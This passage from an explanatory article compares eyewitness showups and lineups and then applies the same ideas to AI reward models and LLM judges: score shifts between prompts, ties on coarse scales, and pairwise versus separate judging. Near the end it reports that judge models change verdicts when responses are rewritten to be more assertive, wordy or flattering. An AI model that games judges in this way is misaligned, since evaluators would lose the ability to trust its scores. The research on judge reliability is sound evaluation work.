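|---|---|---|
| About 5 minutes | 0.30 | 0.18 |
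| 48 hours | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Lineups held after two days still did better than immediate showups. But neither format became significantly worse over the 48 hours, so the experiment can't show how long police could wait before the lineup lost its advantage.

The areas cover more than the researchers observed. They measured each area up to the highest false identification rate in the comparison, which was the showup's. Fair lineups reached a rate of only 11%, so the observed part of their curve can't have an area above 0.11, but their reported pAUC is 0.31. Most of that area must come from extending the curve beyond the data. The ranking does not depend on this extension. In *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues (2017) report pooled rates in which showups produced fewer hits than lineups (59% against 73%) and more false identifications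 (41% against 20%).

These curves use only one of the experiment's two innocent suspects, a man whom witnesses had rarely picked in an earlier study. The other man resembled the thief more closely. The researchers had too little data to draw a curve for him, and they found no reliable difference between formats in how often witnesses picked him. The experiment does not show whether a lineup protects an innocent person who looks very much like the culprit.

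A much larger experiment gives the same ranking. Carlson, Hemby and colleagues (2021), in *Testing encoding specificity and the diagnostic feature-detection theory of eyewitness identification*, analysed the answers of 19,414 people in the United States, who each took one test. Participants imagined that they were about to witness a crime, studied a photograph of an angry young man for five seconds, and watched a two-minute video about animals. They then saw either a showup or a fair lineup of six. All the faces in the test had neutral expressions. Some participants had studied the whole face and others only its inner region, without the hair and ears. The test photographs also showed either whole faces or inner regions.

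The table gives the rates and the d′ calculated from them. For lineups, the false identification rate is a sixth of all picks when the culprit was absent, as in Carlson and colleagues' main analysis.

| Studied, then tested | Showup: hits, false identifications | Showup d′ | Lineup: hits, false identifications | Lineup d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face, whole face | 75%, 23% | 1.43 | 65%, 7% | 1.86 |
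| Inner face, inner face | 60%, 22% | 1.04 | 46%, 9% | 1.25 |
| Inner face, whole face | 50%, 23% | 0.73 | 42%, 9% | 1.12 |
| Whole face, inner face | 47%, 18% | 0.85 | 44%, 9% | 1.19 |

Lineups had fewer hits and fewer false identifications than showups, but their d′ is higher in every row, and they also did better in the researchers' ROC analysis. The simple formula for d′ tends to underestimate it for lineups, so the formula doesn't explain their advantage.

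### Showups with a live person

Participants in these experiments looked at photographs, but in a real showup the witness usually sees the suspect in person. The National Policing Institute, a research organisation in Virginia, studied live showups in a project for the US Department of Justice. In *Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups*, Amendola, Mickes and colleagues (2025) report that 64% of US law enforcement agencies, and 74% of local ones, use showups. They conclude that identifications made with moderate or high confidence are associated with guilt or likely guilt.

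*Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, a journal article by the same researchers (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026), describes the two studies behind this conclusion. In the first, 229 visitors to a science festival in Bristol watched an actor stand about 12 feet away for ten seconds. Five minutes later they saw either the same actor or another of the same sex and race, in different clothes. They correctly identified the same actor 86% of the time and wrongly identified the different actor 6% of the time, which gives a d′ of 2.58. All 72 participants who were certain they had seen the person before were right, as were 92% of those who were certain they had not.

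For the second study, the team collected records of 153 police showups in Denver and Hartford. Two retired prosecutors rated the strength of the other evidence against each suspect, as a stand-in for guilt. With 11 ambiguous cases left out, the evidence was strong for 72 of the 79 suspects whom witnesses had definitely identified, 35 of the 36 they had probably identified, and only 4 of the 10 they had called a possible match. These figures may overstate the witnesses' accuracy, because the prosecutors' files included the outcome of each case and police may look harder for evidence after a confident identification.

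Neither study included lineups, and participants in Bristol had a clear view and a short wait, so the high d′ there doesn't show that live showups are as good as lineups. The studies do show that a witness's confidence can be informative even when there is no other face to compare. The way police present the suspect also matters. Mickes and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment in which the suspect stood beside a police officer as if handcuffed, and witnesses made half of their false identifications with high confidence. The share was 27% in live laboratory showups.

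### Three explanations

The psychologists Wixted and Mickes proposed the diagnostic feature-detection theory in 2014. Suppose a witness describes the culprit as a white man with a long beard. The police look for men who fit this description, so an innocent suspect will have a long beard too. The beard doesn't help the witness tell whether he is guilty, but in a showup it still makes him look familiar. In a fair lineup, all six men have long beards, so the witness can see that the beard doesn't distinguish them and can rely more on features that do, such as the eyes.

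Carlson and colleagues illustrate the theory with four features. Everyone who fits the description shares two of them, while the other two differ between guilty and innocent people. Suppose that guilty suspects match the witness's memory better by 1 unit on each of the two features that differ, and that every feature adds random variation with a variance of 1. A witness who adds up all four features gets a difference of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4}$. Ignoring the two shared features leaves the difference unchanged but reduces the variation:

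$$\frac{1+1}{\sqrt{4}} = 1, \qquad \frac{1+1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.41.$$

The witness has learned nothing new about the culprit. Discriminability improves because the witness has stopped counting irrelevant information.

This is why the researchers cut off the hair and ears. Someone who has studied only the inner face has nothing in memory to match the hair against, so showing the hair in the test adds variation but no evidence. This should lower discriminability in a showup from $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ to $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.58$. In a fair lineup, where everyone's hair is similar, a witness who ignores all shared features should be unaffected. The difference between the formats was in the predicted direction, with the added hair and ears lowering d′ by 0.30 in showups and by 0.13 in lineups. Memory is generally worse when a test picture differs from what people studied, which would explain a loss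 in both formats but not why lineups lost less.

Gary Wells and colleagues favour another explanation, filler siphoning. In a showup, a mistaken identification always lands on an innocent suspect, but in a lineup the witness may pick a filler instead, which harms no one. Fillers also draw some witnesses away from guilty suspects, but not as many, because a guilty suspect usually matches the witness's memory better than the fillers do. On this account, witnesses judge no better in a lineup than in a showup, but the police can sort guilty from innocent suspects better because they know who the fillers are.

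Siphoning certainly happens, but it doesn't necessarily raise the ROC curve. For example, witnesses with a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 1 would identify 69% of guilty and 16% of innocent suspects in a showup. In a fair six-person lineup, if they picked the strongest match above the same criterion, those rates would fall to 56% and 11%. False identifications fall by about a third and hits by only a fifth, but showup witnesses with a stricter criterion of 1.24 would also identify 11% of innocent suspects while identifying 60% of guilty ones. In this example, siphoning does no more than caution would. Colloff and Wixted object on these grounds that the siphoning account lacks a mechanism for raising the curve.

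The remaining explanation is criterion variability. One witness may dread accusing an innocent man, while another is eager to see someone punished. Suppose that half of the witnesses in the example have a criterion of 0 and the other half a criterion of 2, so that the average is still 1:

| Test | Everyone has a criterion of 1 | Half have 0, half have 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Showup: hits, false identifications | 69%, 16% | 62%, 26% |
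| Lineup: hits, false identifications | 56%, 11% | 45%, 9% |

The mixture makes the showup worse on both counts. In a showup, an eager witness with a criterion of 0 says yes to half of all innocent suspects. In a fair six-person lineup, the same witness picks the innocent suspect at most one time in six, because the criterion affects whether the witness picks someone but not which face looks most familiar. Lineups still lose some correct identifications, but showups lose more accuracy overall.

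### Showing the other faces without letting witnesses pick them

An ordinary comparison of lineups and showups can't separate these explanations, because a lineup both displays fillers and lets the witness choose them. Colloff and Wixted therefore tested a format they called a simultaneous showup. It displays the suspect with five similar faces, like a lineup, but a red border marks the suspect and the witness can only say yes or no about him. Witnesses should do better with this format than with an ordinary showup if comparing faces helps, but not if fillers help only by absorbing wrong picks.

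Participants in all three experiments were students in San Diego. They watched two 30-second videos, a mugging and a graffiti attack, and took a test after each. One test showed the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each culprit had a distinctive mark, a tattoo or a black eye, and the researchers had digitally added the same mark to all the other faces.

In Experiment 1, the students spent four minutes on spatial puzzles and then looked at the photograph or photographs for ten seconds before the red border appeared. Those in the simultaneous condition then learned that the other five men were there to help them decide and were not suspects.

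| Experiment | Participants | False identification rates compared | Showup pAUC | Simultaneous showup pAUC | Lineup pAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, both videos | 1,041 | up to 32% | 0.12 | 0.12 | not tested |
| 1, mugging only | same | up to 45% | 0.17 | 0.14 | not tested |
| 1, graffiti only | same | up to 18% | 0.06 | 0.08 | not tested |
| 2, both videos | 1,003 | up to 13% | 0.04 | 0.06 | not tested |
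| 3, both videos | 1,642 | up to 9% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

(Areas are comparable only within a row.)

The five extra faces made no difference overall in Experiment 1. They helped in the graffiti test (p = 0.045), but in the mugging test the result went slightly the other way. Colloff and Wixted attributed the mugging result to their choice of innocent suspect. In a separate study, participants had watched the same mugging video and seen these faces as an ordinary lineup. Of those who picked someone, 45% picked him, although a fair lineup of six would give him about 17%. The figure for the graffiti suspect was 20%. The mugging suspect resembled the culprit more than the other men did, so comparing the faces made him stand out instead of showing what he shared with them.

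The researchers found this explanation after a null result, which is reason for some suspicion, but the other study independently supports it. It also led them to predict that the advantage would appear in both videos with a fairer set of faces. For Experiment 2, they replaced the innocent suspect and another man who looked very much like the mugger. The simultaneous showup then had the higher pAUC overall (p = 0.009). The difference went in the same direction in each video but was not significant in either one alone.

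Experiment 3 added an ordinary lineup and removed the ten-second wait. The researchers drew the innocent suspect and the fillers at random for each participant instead of using the same faces for everyone, so one badly chosen photograph could not decide the result. They also told participants in the simultaneous condition that the fillers showed what an innocent suspect might look like. Both six-face formats, the lineup and the simultaneous condition, had significantly higher curves than the ordinary showup. They did not differ significantly from each other, so being able to choose the fillers had no detectable benefit beyond seeing them.

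The extra faces made participants considerably more cautious as well as more accurate. According to the signal detection model that Colloff and Wixted fitted to Experiment 3, participants identified 34% of innocent suspects in ordinary showups but only 14% in simultaneous showups. They also identified fewer guilty suspects, with the rate falling from 82% to 64%. Comparing only the false identification rates would exaggerate the benefit of the extra faces, because part of the drop came from greater caution.

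Their model also gives an estimate of discriminability, $d_a$, which is a version of d′ for signals with unequal spreads. If innocent faces have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and guilty faces have a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then

$$d_a = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2 + 1)/2}}.$$

In Experiment 2, discriminability ($d_a$) was 1.54 for simultaneous showups and 1.45 for ordinary showups. In Experiment 3, it was 1.56 for the simultaneous showup, 1.25 for the lineup and 1.23 for the ordinary showup. Colloff and Wixted took this as evidence that both six-face formats improve discriminability. The evidence is reasonable for the simultaneous showup but weak for the lineup, which scored only 0.02 higher than the ordinary showup.

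The reported difference between the lineup and the showup was significant, but the test forced both the mean and the spread to be equal across the two procedures, so a difference in spread alone could produce a significant result. The spreads did differ, with $\sigma$ at 1.03 for lineups and 0.68 for showups. A wider spread gives more hits at a strict criterion, so the lineup can have a higher partial curve with almost the same $d_a$. The model also fitted the lineup data badly. The pAUC results are better evidence than these estimates that lineups help.

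### The missing advantage among "no" answers

The advantage in Experiments 1 and 2 came from participants who said yes. Anyone who says no in a showup is still judging a particular face, so Colloff and Wixted could also ask these participants how confident they were and draw the full curve. In Experiment 2, the area under the full curve was 0.83 for simultaneous showups and 0.80 for ordinary ones, not a significant difference (p = 0.18). The model's estimate of d′ for "no" answers was 1.21 in both formats. In Experiment 1, the advantage in the graffiti test was also no longer significant on the full curve. Experiment 3 did not include this analysis.

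The researchers had not predicted this and offer two possible reasons. Participants who said no may have had weaker memories of the culprit, which would leave them less able to use a comparison. Or they may have used the confidence scale inconsistently. Some may have chosen 0 to mean there was no chance the man was guilty, when it was supposed to mean they were completely unsure of their answer.

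Either reason could be right, but the result limits what the experiments establish. Everyone in the simultaneous condition saw the five extra faces, and noticing shared features is supposed to be automatic, so the theory gives no obvious reason why it should help only those who say yes. The difference may not matter much to police, since identifications are what put suspects at risk, but it leaves a gap in a general theory of how comparison improves judgment.

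### Could participants have picked a filler silently?

Participants in a simultaneous showup could not select a filler, but they could still reject the suspect because a filler looked more like the culprit. Fillers would then draw errors away from the suspect without this showing in the data.

Colloff and Wixted think this unlikely because they had told participants that the other men were not suspects. They also argue that the ten-second wait in the first two experiments gave participants more opportunity to settle on another face, yet the advantage was about the same size when they removed the wait in Experiment 3. Neither argument is conclusive, because people can compare faces whatever the instructions say, and Experiment 3 also changed the instructions and the choice of faces. Asking participants afterwards whether another man had looked more like the culprit would be a more direct test,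 though they may not notice or remember every comparison they made.

A stronger reply is that silent picks would not explain the higher curve. If participants said yes only when the suspect was the best match of the six, they would make the same suspect identifications as in a lineup, and in the earlier example, siphoning alone left the lineup slightly below the showup's curve. Silent picks could explain Colloff and Wixted's result only if they had some effect that this simple model leaves out.

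### What simulated witnesses show

Wetmore and colleagues tested siphoning in 2017 with WITNESS, a more detailed computer model of eyewitness memory. It represents the culprit's face as a list of 100 random numbers between −1 and 1. A simulated witness's memory keeps some of these numbers and replaces the rest with random ones. The program makes innocent suspects and fillers by copying a chosen share of the culprit's numbers. It multiplies each number in a face by the corresponding number in memory and adds up the products. The witness picks the face with the highest total if that total exceeds a criterion. Each run simulates 10,000 witnesses.

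Because this model cannot discount shared features, any advantage for fair lineups with a fixed criterion must come from the fillers. When innocent people shared 30% of the culprit's features, showups and lineups had the same curve. At 60%, the curves separated slightly among less confident identifications. At 75%, lineups had a visible advantage, but lineups of 3, 6 and 12 did equally well. If the main benefit were that fillers absorb errors, we would expect more fillers to help more.

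The researchers then fitted the model to the purse-theft experiment. It closely reproduced the lineup results but predicted that witnesses would identify the innocent suspect in 11% of showups, when the actual figure was 41%. Fitting the showups instead would have made the lineup predictions wrong, so siphoning could not account for the size of the difference.

Letting the criterion vary between witnesses solved the problem. In the best fit, the criterion's standard deviation was 80% of its average. This variation hardly affected lineups in the simulations but made showups worse, as in the example with eager and cautious witnesses. Defenders of siphoning had argued that it would improve lineups by making fillers absorb more errors.

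These simulations weaken the case for siphoning more than they strengthen the case for criterion variability. The good fit shows that variability of this size could produce the gap, but not that real witnesses vary this much. The researchers did not fit a version with feature discounting, so they could not compare the two explanations directly. Criterion variability also does not easily explain the simultaneous showup result, because witnesses there still give a yes-or-no answer about one man. Colloff and Wixted acknowledge that seeing other faces might somehow make witnesses' criteria more alike, but point out that the explanation does not predict this.

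### How far feature comparison explains the results

Colloff and Wixted's experiments are strong evidence that being able to pick a filler isn't the only reason witnesses do better with lineups. The theory that witnesses also benefit by discounting features everyone in the lineup shares is less certain, because it has a mixed record elsewhere.

Sequential lineups should be a good test of the theory, since witnesses discover what the faces share only as they go along. In a 2012 experiment that Wetmore and colleagues describe, sequential lineups were no better than showups when the suspect came second but were better when the suspect came fifth, as the theory would predict. However, *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* reports no easily detected difference in underlying discriminability between sequential and simultaneous lineups, contrary to a key prediction of the theory.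 Its explanation allows for the possibility that comparing faces helps but that something else cancels the benefit, such as the difficulty of choosing among more faces at once.

The eye-movement experiment by Pennekamp and colleagues had neither showups nor target-absent lineups, so it can't show whether lineups help people reject an innocent suspect.

The purse-theft experiment also tested biased lineups, in which the fillers were poor matches for the thief. Such fillers should neither reveal many shared features nor attract many wrong picks, and the researchers had expected showups to do better. But biased lineups produced more hits and fewer false identifications than showups, and their pAUC of 0.28 was close to the 0.31 for fair lineups. Fillers may therefore help for some reason that doesn't depend on close resemblance. Colloff and Wixted's design could test this if it added a condition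 in which the suspect appears with five faces that look little like him. If those faces also raised the curve, discounting shared features could not be the whole explanation.

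## Judging responses one at a time or side by side

Witnesses may do better with lineups because they can compare faces, because some wrong picks land on fillers instead of the suspect, or because lineups even out differences in witnesses' criterion, meaning how readily they pick someone. Fillers can't help in best-of-N, where every wrong pick counts. Comparison could help a judge model that reads several responses together, but not a scalar reward model, which scores each response separately. Differences in criterion can affect both kinds of model, and in scalar reward models they result from how developers train the models.

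### Scalar scores do not depend on the alternatives

A scalar reward model that gives "Canberra" a score of 2.0 alone also gives it 2.0 next to "Sydney" or among 31 other answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this fixed score among the limitations of the Bradley–Terry model. Testing with pairs instead of single responses therefore changes the statistic that the tester reports, but not how the model judges.

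The new statistic resembles a lineup in one way. According to the feature-detection theory, witnesses disregard a beard that all six men share. Subtracting one response's score from the other's likewise removes anything that adds equally to both. If politeness is worth half a point and both responses are polite, the half points cancel.

But subtracting one score from the other can't correct a mistake in either. Suppose a flawed proof scores highly because its error is hard to spot. Scoring a valid proof as well doesn't change the flawed proof's score. A judge model given both proofs could detect that they conflict at the fourth step and check that step.

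Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change which response wins. Adding a constant doesn't either. A pass mark, however, works well only if a given score means the same thing on every prompt.

### One pass mark for many prompts

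Bradley–Terry training gives scores no such common meaning. Suppose a model scores two responses to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Response | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra (correct) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney (wrong) | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Proof that √2 is irrational | Valid proof | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Proof that √2 is irrational | Flawed proof | −0.5 | −0.5 |

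The adjusted scores are 4 points lower for the first prompt and unchanged for the second. The correct response leads by 1.5 on each prompt in both columns, so the loss is 0.20 per pair and pairwise accuracy is 100%.

With the adjusted scores, a pass mark of 0 accepts both correct responses and rejects both wrong ones. With the original scores, no pass mark does this, because any mark low enough to accept the valid proof also accepts "Sydney". A pass mark of 2, for example, accepts both answers about the capital and rejects both proofs, so it judges only two of the four responses correctly, no better than chance.

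The same holds for any shift $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the response:

$$[r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses this identity to show that such a shift changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor any ranking of responses to the same prompt. Training therefore does not favor one set of shifts over another.

A shift $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt closely matches criterion variability in witnesses. Accepting a response when $r(x,y)+c(x)$ exceeds a pass mark $k$ is the same as accepting it when $r(x,y)$ exceeds $k-c(x)$. The model therefore accepts responses more readily on prompts with a higher shift, just as some witnesses make identifications more readily than others. Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt removes the problem because they all share the same shift. Similarly, differences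 between witnesses affect lineups less than showups.

Suppose d′ is 1.5 for responses to the same prompt, and the shifts between prompts have a standard deviation of 1, the same as the spread among wrong responses to one prompt. With a single pass mark for all prompts, the variances add, so the effective d′ falls to $1.5/\sqrt{2}$, or 1.06. The best pass mark then judges 70% of single responses correctly, down from 77% without the shifts, while accuracy on pairs from the same prompt stays at 86%. Pairs now look 16 points easier than single responses, even though the model never compares responses.

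The scores of real reward models shift between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six models on HelpSteer2, a collection of prompts and responses that people rated for helpfulness. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores, but for practically none of the variance in the human ratings. The team also set a pass mark for each model that kept 30% of the responses in one half of an older collection, HelpSteer. These marks kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2.

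Subtracting each prompt's average score before applying a pass mark made the selection of responses worse when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried it on HelpSteer. They estimated the average from twelve other responses to the same prompt, kept the top-scoring 30% of responses, and looked up their human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The selection was worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It was also worse for two judge models that the team queried in November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (by 0.10) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (by 0.22).

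The shifts therefore contained useful information. In HelpSteer, unlike HelpSteer2, some prompts had better responses overall than others, and the models' scores partly reflected this. A high average score may mean that most responses to the prompt are good, whereas a witness's eagerness is not evidence about the suspect. Whether to remove the shifts depends on how much actual response quality varies from prompt to prompt.

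Training on ratings is another solution, because a model that must predict ratings can't shift its scores freely. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether the loss included each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with the averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher, but its pairwise accuracy was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%), so a benchmark of pairs would have ranked it below the model that selected lower-rated responses. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proposes letting annotators reject every response to a prompt, so that the model can learn a separate threshold for each prompt.

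### Good correlation, poor choices

Judge models can also agree with people about which prompts have good responses, yet be unable to pick the best response to any one prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each response on its own, from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

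Across all responses, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would consider usable. It fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, and these differences don't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt.

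To measure how useful the choices were, Landesberg calculated what share of the possible gain over a random choice the judge achieved:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}.$$

Suppose the four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The best choice scores 0.90 and a random choice averages 0.74. If a judge gives all four the same score, the system has to choose at random, so recovery is zero. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0% over the 5,000 prompts. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

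Landesberg then tested five other judges on 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation across all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation was lower within prompts than overall for every judge, but GPT-5.2 still made fairly good choices. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and left recovery almost unchanged. The gap was smaller on 512 mathematics prompts (0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts), where the reference was whether the answer was correct and most of the variation lay within prompts.

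GPT-5 had trouble partly because it used only about 20 different scores. Two responses to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time, and two or more responses almost always tied for the top score. Landesberg therefore showed the same judge 7,000 pairs of responses side by side and asked which response was better. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though about 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which raised recovery. In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 had given equal scores to responses with different reference scores. It chose the better response in 78.5% of those pairs when comparing them side by side.

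The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four responses per prompt. Landesberg compared scoring each response once with judging all six possible pairs, and also simulated judging only four of the pairs.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six pairs | Recovery, four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

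Judging all six pairs gave worse choices and used more than twice as many tokens. The choices may have been worse because a pairwise verdict records which response won but not by how much. However, the samples are small. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was also nearly four times as high as in the main experiment, so the two tests must differ in more than the format.

An analysis of 3,741 prompts from the main experiment suggested the opposite. Recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% when Landesberg combined the available pairwise verdicts, but only 0.02% of those prompts had verdicts on all six pairs. These results show that side-by-side judging can help a judge choose between two responses, but not whether it also helps with four.

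### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

Pairwise judging can look better simply because separate scores produce ties. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 pairs of responses to users with a long conversation history. In each pair, one response used the history properly and the other contained a planted error, such as following a preference the user had since changed. Five judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B) rated each response from 1 to 5 and also compared the two side by side. Their pooled accuracy was 63.0% with separate ratings and 89.0% side by side.

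With separate ratings, though, 35.9% of the pairs were ties, which Liu and colleagues counted as failures. The judges rated the wrong response higher in only about 1% of pairs. A system that had to choose would break ties at random and get half of them right, so its accuracy would be about 81%. The advantage of side-by-side judging then falls from 26 percentage points to 8.

*OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports a similar test on 500 pairs of solutions to programming-contest problems, one correct and one wrong. When the judge assessed each solution separately, it gave the right verdict on both solutions in a pair 59.2% of the time. When it compared the two, it chose correctly 86.2% of the time. The table also shows the result of breaking ties at random for all three experiments.

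| Test | Separate judgments, ties as failures | Separate judgments, ties as half | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landesberg, 7,000 pairs | about 30% | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, 403 pairs | 63.0% | 81% | 89.0% |
| *OpenDeepThink*, 500 pairs | 59.2% | 79% | 86.2% |

Side-by-side judging still does better in every row, but even this comparison isn't quite fair, because a judge may distinguish between responses more finely than its scale can record. For *OpenDeepThink*, signal detection theory can estimate how well separate judgments could have done. The judge accepted 96.4% of correct solutions and 37.8% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.80 + 0.31 = 2.11. If the scale recorded these distinctions in full, the pairwise accuracy of separate judgments should be $\Phi(2.11/\sqrt{2})$, or 93%.

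The actual figure of 86.2% is lower, so this result gives no evidence that seeing both solutions made the judge better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. The estimate assumes that the judge's impressions of correct and wrong solutions vary equally, and a single pair of rates is not enough to confirm this. Still, the rise from 59% to 86% could have happened without any benefit from comparison.

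If coarse scales are the problem, finer ones should help. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this by having language models sort documents by relevance to a search query. They compared listwise ranking with separate scoring for four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) on ten public datasets, using NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

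On one dataset, GPT-4o scored 0.645 when it could only label documents relevant or irrelevant, 0.737 when it used an 11-point scale, and 0.747 when it ranked documents in a list. Most of the apparent advantage of ranking disappeared with the finer scale. Ranking was significantly better than 11-point scoring in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset.

Godfrey and colleagues also asked the models to give scores while ranking, and measured the area under the ROC curve. Reading the documents together significantly increased the area in 10 of the 40 combinations, but in 15 others both ranking methods they tried significantly reduced it. Ranking beat separate scoring for every model on two new collections of tax and accounting documents, though usually by a small margin. These collections are a useful check because the models could not have seen their relevance labels in training.

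A finer scale doesn't guarantee fewer ties. GPT-5 used little of Landesberg's 0-to-100 scale. Even after Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings per response, their two Claude judges still tied on 27% and 36% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Averaging also doesn't necessarily improve choices much. When Landesberg averaged five scores per response on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. This small gain suggests that ties weren't the whole problem.

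*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) provides better evidence that comparison itself helps. In its experiments, the open model GPT-OSS-20B judged its own solutions either one at a time or in groups of four, with the same budget for both. Judging in groups reduced random variation between repeated judgments, partly because each call covered four solutions, so the budget allowed more judgments of each. It also reduced consistent error in one direction. Extra judgments cannot explain that reduction, because averaging doesn't remove an error that repeats each time.

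*V1* (2026) also finds that GPT-OSS-20B chooses better among its own solutions to programming problems when it compares them in pairs than when it scores them separately. The proposed reason is that separate scores vary a lot, mean different things in different contexts, and are often too high for plausible but incorrect solutions. That explanation combines criterion variability with poor discrimination, so the result doesn't show how much comparison helps with each.

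Comparison can also help during training, even if the finished judge evaluates one response at a time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a small judge trained on pairs made from its ordinary training examples. Its macro-F1 score when judging responses individually rose by 2.5 points to 90.4. Macro-F1 measures classification accuracy and has a maximum of 100.

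Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, trained a judge to score responses separately, rewarding it for scoring the preferred response above the rejected one. They compared it with a scalar reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter model and trained on the same preferences. The scalar model did better on RewardBench (86.3% against 84.3%), but the judge did better on another benchmark of pairs, RM-Bench (78.7% against 70.3%). When each picked the best of eight responses from a small model, the judge's picks also beat a fixed opponent more often (20.0% against 14.7%). Neither model compared responses when scoring them, so a judge can benefit from comparisons in training without needing them in the test.

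### When comparison misleads

A response can stand out for the wrong reason, as the innocent suspect did in Colloff and Wixted's first mugging test. If two responses are equally correct but one sounds more confident, confidence is the most obvious difference between them, and judging them side by side may give it too much weight.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 as judges for this weakness. They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human evaluations, and recorded which response each judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the judges evaluate the pair again. The judges switched their preference in about 35% of cases when comparing the responses side by side, but in only about 9% when scoring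 them separately.

These figures show how easily the verdicts changed, not how often they were wrong. A capable model's rewrite might improve a weak response, which would make the switch correct. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran another experiment using instructions with formatting rules that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs. Both responses in each pair followed all the rules, and the judges had to assess only whether they did. When the judges scored responses separately, they correctly rated 85% to 93% of the pairs as ties. When they compared responses side by side, they called only 2% to 7% ties, although they were allowed to do so.

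This complicates the case against ties. In Landesberg's data, many ties hid real differences in quality, which side-by-side judging revealed. In Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test, the responses had no relevant difference, so the judges could choose only by irrelevant ones. A coarse scale hides both kinds of difference. Which format is better therefore depends partly on how often responses really differ in quality and on whether their other differences mislead judges.

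Landesberg also cites Jeong and colleagues' *The Comparative Trap* (2025), which found that pairwise comparison can amplify a judge's biases. Those effects depend on the task and the wording of the prompt.

Newer judges may be harder to mislead. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On JudgeBench, whose pairs have objectively correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each chose the right response 96% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. Norman and colleagues also found almost no correlation between response length and the judges' verdicts on MT-Bench.

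But that correlation was also close to zero for Llama 3.3 70B, which switched 39% of its pairwise preferences when Tripathi and colleagues made responses wordier. A low correlation on ordinary pairs therefore doesn't show that a judge would resist responses written to exploit it. Repeating their test with current judges would measure that resistance more directly.

### Order effects

A judge model comparing two responses side by side may choose differently when the tester swaps their order. RewardBench lists the better response first in every pair. This is harmless for a scalar model, but a judge that always chose the first response would score 100%. Norman and colleagues therefore randomised the order.

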